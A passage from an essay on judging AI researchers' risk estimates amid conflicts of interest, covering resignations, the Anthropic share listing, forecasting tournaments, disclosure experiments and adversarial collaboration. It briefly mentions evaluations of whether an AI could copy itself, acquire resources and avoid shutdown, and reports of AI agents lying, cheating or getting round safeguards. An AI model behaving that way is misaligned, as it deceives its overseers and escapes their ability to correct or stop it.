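This unusually candid account describes a motive that the accusations about share prices don't cover: raising the alarm can make people feel important. But finding a bad reason for a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. The translation test is also less neutral than it looks, because "pre-driven" suggests that engineers wrote down the rules in advance, while modern AI systems learn most of their behaviour from data. The writer then argued, in what they called a very rough draft, that the probability of AI safety work being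 effective might be below 10⁻⁵⁰. Nobody has evidence that could support a number like that. The writer seems to have overcorrected for the bias they had noticed.

Readers of the forum thanked the writer and asked for more arguments. That is to the forum's credit, and it also means that the writer lost little approval there by doubting the shared belief.

### LeCun by the same standard

LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant the effective altruism movement. He called Amodei "deluded".

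LeCun has an agenda too, in the same sense. In June 2026, Constantin reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was predicting the collapse of a bubble at competing AI companies while raising $1 billion for his own. His public positions suit a founder in that situation well, because regulators have little reason to restrict his company if AI is safe, and investors have reason to look elsewhere if the leading companies are overvalued and careless.

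The arguments in Amodei's defence also apply to LeCun. By 2019, years before he founded his company, LeCun was already playing down the prospect of AGI soon, so the company's funding can't be the source of his scepticism. He did, however, work for Meta, another large AI developer, for much of that time. He also has independent support on at least one point, since Mitchell agrees that the Hugging Face incident came from bad security. Listeners have some reason to discount LeCun's word because of his company, about as much as they have to discount Amodei's because of his Anthropic shares, but that doesn't justify ignoring LeCun's arguments.

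Alexander isn't quite even-handed about motives. In an essay that argues against attributing warnings about AI to money, he mentions in brackets that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. LeCun in turn questions the motives of people who are worried when he dismisses safety researchers for their agenda.

### How far testimony should move a listener

In one online discussion, a participant asked how someone who sincerely believes that AGI is imminent could ever get policymakers to listen, when people who profit from hype say the same thing. Such statements are therefore weak evidence. Suppose an AI company employee has a 60% chance of publicly warning about AI if the risk is high, and a 50% chance if it is low, because a warning brings attention either way. Dividing 60 by 50 gives a *likelihood ratio* of 1.2, and a listener should multiply the odds that the risk is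 high by this number. A listener who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 1.2 to 4, which is about 23%.

Now suppose the employee has a 10% chance of resigning at great personal sacrifice if the risk is high, and a 2% chance if it is low. The ratio is 5, so a resignation would raise the same listener's probability that the risk is high from 20% to 56%.

People resign over what they believe, so the actual size of the risk affects their decision only if it has affected their belief. It is more realistic to assume that 10% of the employees who *believe* the risk is high would resign, along with 2% of the others, who might want attention or have quarrelled with a manager. The ratio of 5 then measures how strongly a resignation indicates that the person sincerely believes the risk is high. How strongly it indicates that the risk is actually high depends on how well employees judge the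 risk, as these made-up figures show.

| Employees who believe the risk is high, if it is high / if it is low | Chance that one resigns, if high / if low | Ratio | A listener at 20% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 50% | 6.8% / 6.0% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 80% / 20% | 8.4% / 3.6% | 2.3 | 37% |
| 100% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 5 | 56% |

In the top row, even a sacrifice that proved sincerity beyond doubt would have a ratio of only 1.2, because the employees' beliefs are only that informative. It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. People who work on AI have shown some skill at forecasting its progress, but forecasting accuracy in the 2022 tournament showed no link to estimates of long-term risk, so the bottom row surely greatly overstates how informative the employees' beliefs are.

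Knowing that Coxon was sincere is still useful because it removes the suspicion that he was advertising Anthropic. A listener who had been ignoring him for that reason should start paying attention to his arguments.

### What a sacrifice of money leaves in place

Someone who gives up shares may keep every other motive, including the desire for attention and approval. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within a week, which paddo calculates as 28 times as many as those of Jan Leike, who had earlier resigned from OpenAI. That implies about six million views for Leike, so a researcher planning to resign could expect a large audience even without Coxon's luck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should obviously leave, and that public resignations work. A worried employee whose friends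 agree with Mowshowitz may lose money by resigning but gain their respect. If the friends prefer Alexander's view that some good people should stay, the employee may gain their respect by staying.

A sacrifice also gives people a reason to keep believing in the danger, so what Coxon told colleagues in August would be better evidence than anything he says next year.

News agencies also report resignations but not researchers' decisions to stay. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) covered Coxon's resignation because 100 million people had seen the posts. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. Suppose each independently has a 0.5% chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year if the risk is high, and a 0.1% chance if it is low. A resignation by an employee chosen in advance is still five times as likely if the risk is high. But the chance that at least one of the 5,300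 resigns is more than 99% in both cases, so hearing of one resignation tells people almost nothing about the risk. The number of resignations would be far more informative, because it should be about 5 if the risk is low and about 27 if it is high. Alexander says that dozens of people have left AI companies to warn about the technology, but they left several companies over several years, and no one has compared their number with the number who could have done so.

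The test also favours experts who think the risk is high, because an employee with that view can resign in protest. An employee who thinks the risk is low has nothing to protest about, and newspapers would not cover a resignation on those grounds. The closest equivalent would be a well-known campaigner who closed an organisation after concluding that the danger was small. Such campaigners are bound to be rarer than worried employees, if only because AI companies employ many more people than campaigns do.

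### What the share listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Its employees' holdings were reportedly worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though they surely aren't divided equally (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). If news about the company moves the share price by 1%, the average holding changes by about $440,000. Staff had a financial interest before the shares were listed, but now they can look up how much bad news lowers the value of their holdings.

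According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million Anthropic shares on the first day, worth about $28 billion at the price two days later. More shares become available for sale on 15 December and at intervals over the following year. People still waiting to sell have an unusually direct reason to care what investors think, so a p(doom) from one of them deserves somewhat more suspicion of bias toward whatever the listener thinks investors prefer.

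Once employees have sold their shares, the price will matter less to them and they may speak more freely. They can also afford to leave. Palazzolo raises the possibility of mass departures in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, and these would be difficult to interpret. Suppose 10% of worried employees and 2% of the rest would have left in an ordinary year, and that new wealth leads another 20% of each group to go, perhaps to retire early or start companies. Worried employees would then be about 1.4 times as likely to leave as the rest (30% against 22%), down from 5 times. A researcher who resigns with a warning in 2027, after selling $44 million of shares, may be as frightened as Coxon was, but the resignation will be weaker evidence of it.

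## Which safeguards work better than status

A resignation is some evidence of a researcher's motives, but few researchers resign, and listeners can only guess at everyone else's. Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk at METR, argues in *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) that scientific institutions avoid this problem by not relying on anyone's motives. She writes that everybody has biases and conflicts of interest, and that "personal virtue isn't as verifiable or scalable" as a set of rules. Her examples include peer review and preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before running it. Courts similarly make juries ignore rumours about the defendant, even though some rumours are true. Forecasting has its own procedures, and researchers have tested several.

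### Training, teams and scores

The best results come from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It competed in a four-year series of tournaments on world politics that American intelligence agencies sponsored. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a training course of less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group. A 10% improvement would offset the increase in Brier score from saying 20% instead of 10% in the earlier example.

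Mellers et al. (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions and found that training, working in teams, and grouping the best performers together all improved calibration and made people better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project won by adding prediction markets and better ways of averaging forecasts.

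People in the tournaments still wanted status, but they had to earn it through accuracy, because scores rather than job titles determined who got into the elite teams. This is probably the method's most attractive feature for a field in which reputation can be such a poor guide to accuracy.

But the trials measured accuracy, not resistance to a conflict of interest. Most of the forecasters presumably had nothing to gain from a particular result in a foreign election, so we don't know whether an hour's training would help someone with millions of dollars in AI shares. The questions also covered short periods. In a later comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days, while a forecast about 2100 can't be checked for more than a hundred times as long.

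Tournaments might also make opponents more moderate. *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) proposes that people who have to state probabilities and track their accuracy will become more flexible, and that their views will converge on the facts. This requires forecasters to learn the outcomes. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, most outcomes were not yet known, and the two sides barely changed their views.

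### Scoring a forecast against other forecasts

When events can't settle a question in time, organisers can use *reciprocal scoring*, which scores each forecast against other people's forecasts. Roughly, an organiser asks two groups of forecasters with good records the same question and doesn't let the groups communicate. Each person earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. A forecaster who believes the other group is studying the evidence carefully has no better way to predict its median than to study it carefully too. The 2022 tournament's bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts worked on the same principle.

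The method's weakness is that it rewards any answer people expect each other to give, whether or not it is true. Suppose every forecaster privately puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% but thinks the respectable answer is 1%. If the penalty is the squared gap from the other group's median, and the others say 1%, a forecaster who says 1% gets no penalty and one who says 10% gets a penalty of 0.0081. Without conferring, everyone says 1% and gets a perfect score, and the organiser sees two independent groups in complete agreement. The same would happen at 30% if forecasters thought that was the respectable answer.

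Reciprocal scoring also penalises forecasters for using private knowledge. Suppose a researcher has seen an unreleased model that moves her own estimate from 5% to 20%. If the other group hasn't seen it and will say 5%, her highest-scoring answer is still 5%. The method therefore discards the information that might make an insider worth asking. Like concern for reputation, the organiser's payments pull her towards the consensus.

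Organisers can reduce the problem by including questions whose answers will be known soon, which gives each forecaster a reason to expect honest work from the others. They can also ask forecasters for their own view separately from their guess about the group's view. But organisers still have to decide which group to trust before they can score forecasts against that group's, and the choice affects the answer. In 2022, a forecaster trying to match the superforecasters' median on extinction from AI should have said 0.38%, while one trying to match the experts' median should have said 3%.

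### What happens when advisers admit a conflict

Disclosure takes much less effort, and many journals, regulators and broadcasters already require it. In an experiment with jars of coins, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*) found that disclosure could leave listeners worse off, even though knowing about an adviser's stake should in theory let them allow for it.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment with 147 students, some of whom acted as advisers and the rest as estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and earned money for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one version of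 the experiment, estimators could read about this second incentive in a note in large type under the suggestion. The table shows averages for six jars, which held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
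| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure roughly doubled how much advisers with a conflict exaggerated their estimates, from $3.32 to $7.10. Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect psychologists call *moral licensing*. In a later experiment, people judged misleading advice to be less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

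The estimators did discount the advice, but not enough. Advisers with a disclosed conflict gave suggestions almost $8 higher than those from advisers paid for accuracy, but the gap between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $4. With disclosure, the average guess came within two cents of the true average, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset most people's tendency to underestimate the jars' value. Their guesses about individual jars became less accurate.

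Cain saw this problem and repeated the experiment with 261 people and four real houses in Pittsburgh, whose values people could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed one $255,000. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

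Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow advice they distrust. Loewenstein and his co-authors describe another experiment, in which advisers earned a prize if the other person chose the worse of two dice rolls. Of the people who received bad advice, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the prize and 81% when the adviser told them. Those who were told said they trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable turning it down, and they were less likely to follow it if they could choose in private. A minister who hears a p(doom) from a chief executive in person might feel the same pressure, but someone reading it at home presumably wouldn't.

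Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that most of those experiments tested deliberate lying. Advisers knew the range containing the true answer, and many gave advice outside it, so listeners could catch or punish them. Doctors with ties to a drug company, by contrast, usually believe their own advice. The objection applies even more strongly to AI risk, where nobody knows the true range and no listener can show that an estimate was a lie. Readers who learn that a researcher owns Anthropic shares also don't know the direction of the bias, which the estimators in Cain's experiments did.

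Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose between payment if a listener guessed accurately and a larger payment if the listener guessed far too high. When the choice stayed secret, 63% chose the larger payment, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. The share of listeners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. A professor can avoid a conflict by turning down an AI company's consulting fee, but an employee paid partly in shares can't easily avoid one. A disclosure rule would therefore probably do more good among academics and government advisers than among company staff.

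### Making opponents work together

Another way to counter bias is an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposite views work on each other's arguments. Both sides agree to describe each other's views fairly and to say beforehand what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results.

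The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned people, mostly AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours taking part and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each person had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise the opponent's position. The table shows median answers. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

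| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: first answer | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has a severe bad outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

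Even the small change in estimates came mostly from outside the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might give an event a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and say their estimate would fall to about 6% if it happened and rise to about 30% if it didn't. One of the best of some 250 ideas was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, so most of their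 disagreement would remain whatever happened by 2030.

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle. Rosenberg and his co-authors don't rule out motivated reasoning, but they also found a more ordinary explanation for the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as our own, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both starting points are reasonable, and no test result from the next few years will show which is the better guide to 2100.

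One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Participants may have wanted to fit in, which would be close to identity-protective cognition. The researchers think it more likely that participants trusted their peers' judgement and would take a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Under either explanation, ten similar estimates from one camp provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

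Few participants changed their minds, but that doesn't make the exercise a failure. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and scholars in other fields don't often give up their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had tried adversarial collaboration reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated. The AI exercise also showed that much of the dispute is about timing, since the two groups were fairly close on the next thousand years. Superforecasters have since come to expect AGI much sooner, so the disagreement about timing may now be smaller.

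The project may itself have been biased. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and some of the reading for the sceptics. If this was meant to help the concerned side, it had little effect.

### Promising in advance to reconsider

Tetlock's experts often made excuses after a forecast failed, and one way to prevent this is to say beforehand what would count as failure. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a June 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long worried about AI, proposed that the whole community pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt "basically like it does today". The writer compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if it falls to a set price.

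The writer accepted that AI might be dangerous, but suspected that people were projecting personal distress onto the world, and that this explained some of the dread. If so, the danger would always seem to be growing and AGI would always seem close. This theory about motives could explain almost anything worried people say, and the writer admitted that it would be hard to disprove. The writer set a future date for checking it, to make it easier to test.

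Commenters objected that 2028 was a poor choice. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they already expected a quiet 2028 and would have little reason to change their minds after one. Another pointed out that a delay is very weak evidence about how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes.

The writer also couldn't say precisely what "like today" meant. If the phrase refers to what AI can do, the condition has almost certainly failed, because since June 2025 AI has gone from struggling with research mathematics to solving hundreds of important open problems. But the post also describes the test as whether there is more evidence of "increasing direness" than of actual doom. On that reading the condition is being met so far, because the warnings have become graver and no catastrophe has happened. In January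 2028 both sides will be able to claim that the test proved them right. A later reply in the same discussion suggests that the writer had already stopped supporting the policy.

A better commitment would name an observable event, a date and the size of the change. A worried forecaster could promise to halve their p(doom) if AI systems still can't do a specified research task without help by 2030, and a sceptic could promise to double theirs if the systems can. Each would have to choose an event that the two theories predict differently, and the adversarial collaboration showed how hard such events are to find. The promise would also need witnesses, since only they could enforce it.

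### What procedures cost

Cotra thinks scientific procedure has drawbacks. Rules that keep out bad arguments also delay good ones, and a field that waits for evidence everyone can accept will reach correct conclusions later than its most far-sighted members. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and by Cotra's reckoning anything like a scientific consensus took about eighty years to follow.

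AI can change before a study of it is finished. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial and found that the AI tools of early that year made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their usual work without AI. As a result, a trial design that would have been good a year earlier no longer worked.

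Cotra thinks these slow standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed". Still, she has more sympathy than most people worried about AI for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against basing policy on p(doom). She expects governments with looser standards of evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI laws. She hopes the evidence will accumulate as fast as AI improves. Researchers have already recorded thousands of cases of AI agents lying, cheating or getting round safeguards.

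This is a persuasive case for procedures in general, but procedures protect against some biases more than others. As with the sponsored drug trials, peer review can catch a badly run safety test but can't make a company run a test it would rather avoid.

### Forecasters without shares

AI forecasters now roughly match the best people on short questions, so they might seem to need none of these safeguards. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this result on the institute's own test. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* describe a contest in early 2026 between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, which could easily have been chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

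Some of this skill may come from copying prediction markets, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on some questions. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the test did worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also questions whether the leading systems do more than combine market prices. Good Judgment supplies forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. An AI that copies the market will also copy its biases, and there is no useful market for human extinction because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

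AI forecasters also share at least one human weakness. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, but AI seems to have solved one by September. The AI forecasters may have learned this caution from human writing, or the pace of AI may be hard for anyone to predict. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters were also weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely a crash is if a particular party wins. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions. Most useful questions about AI risk are conditional, because people want to know how much a particular law or safety measure would reduce the danger.

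A company that trains a model influences its answers about the dangers of AI, and has the same commercial reasons as its executives to prefer some answers to others. It could shift the model's p(doom) unintentionally, for instance by rewarding answers that its staff find sensible. Comparing models from rival companies would reveal some of this bias, but not biases that the companies share or that the models all learned from the same texts.

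One advantage of AI forecasters over human experts is that researchers can rerun them. Murrie and his colleagues had to recruit 108 forensic experts to find out whether working for one side changed their scores. A researcher could ask an AI forecaster for the same estimate a thousand times, telling it in half of the runs that it works for an AI company and in the other half that it works for a campaign against one. If the answers differed between the two halves, the researcher would know the direction and size of that bias, which nobody can measure for Hubinger or LeCun.
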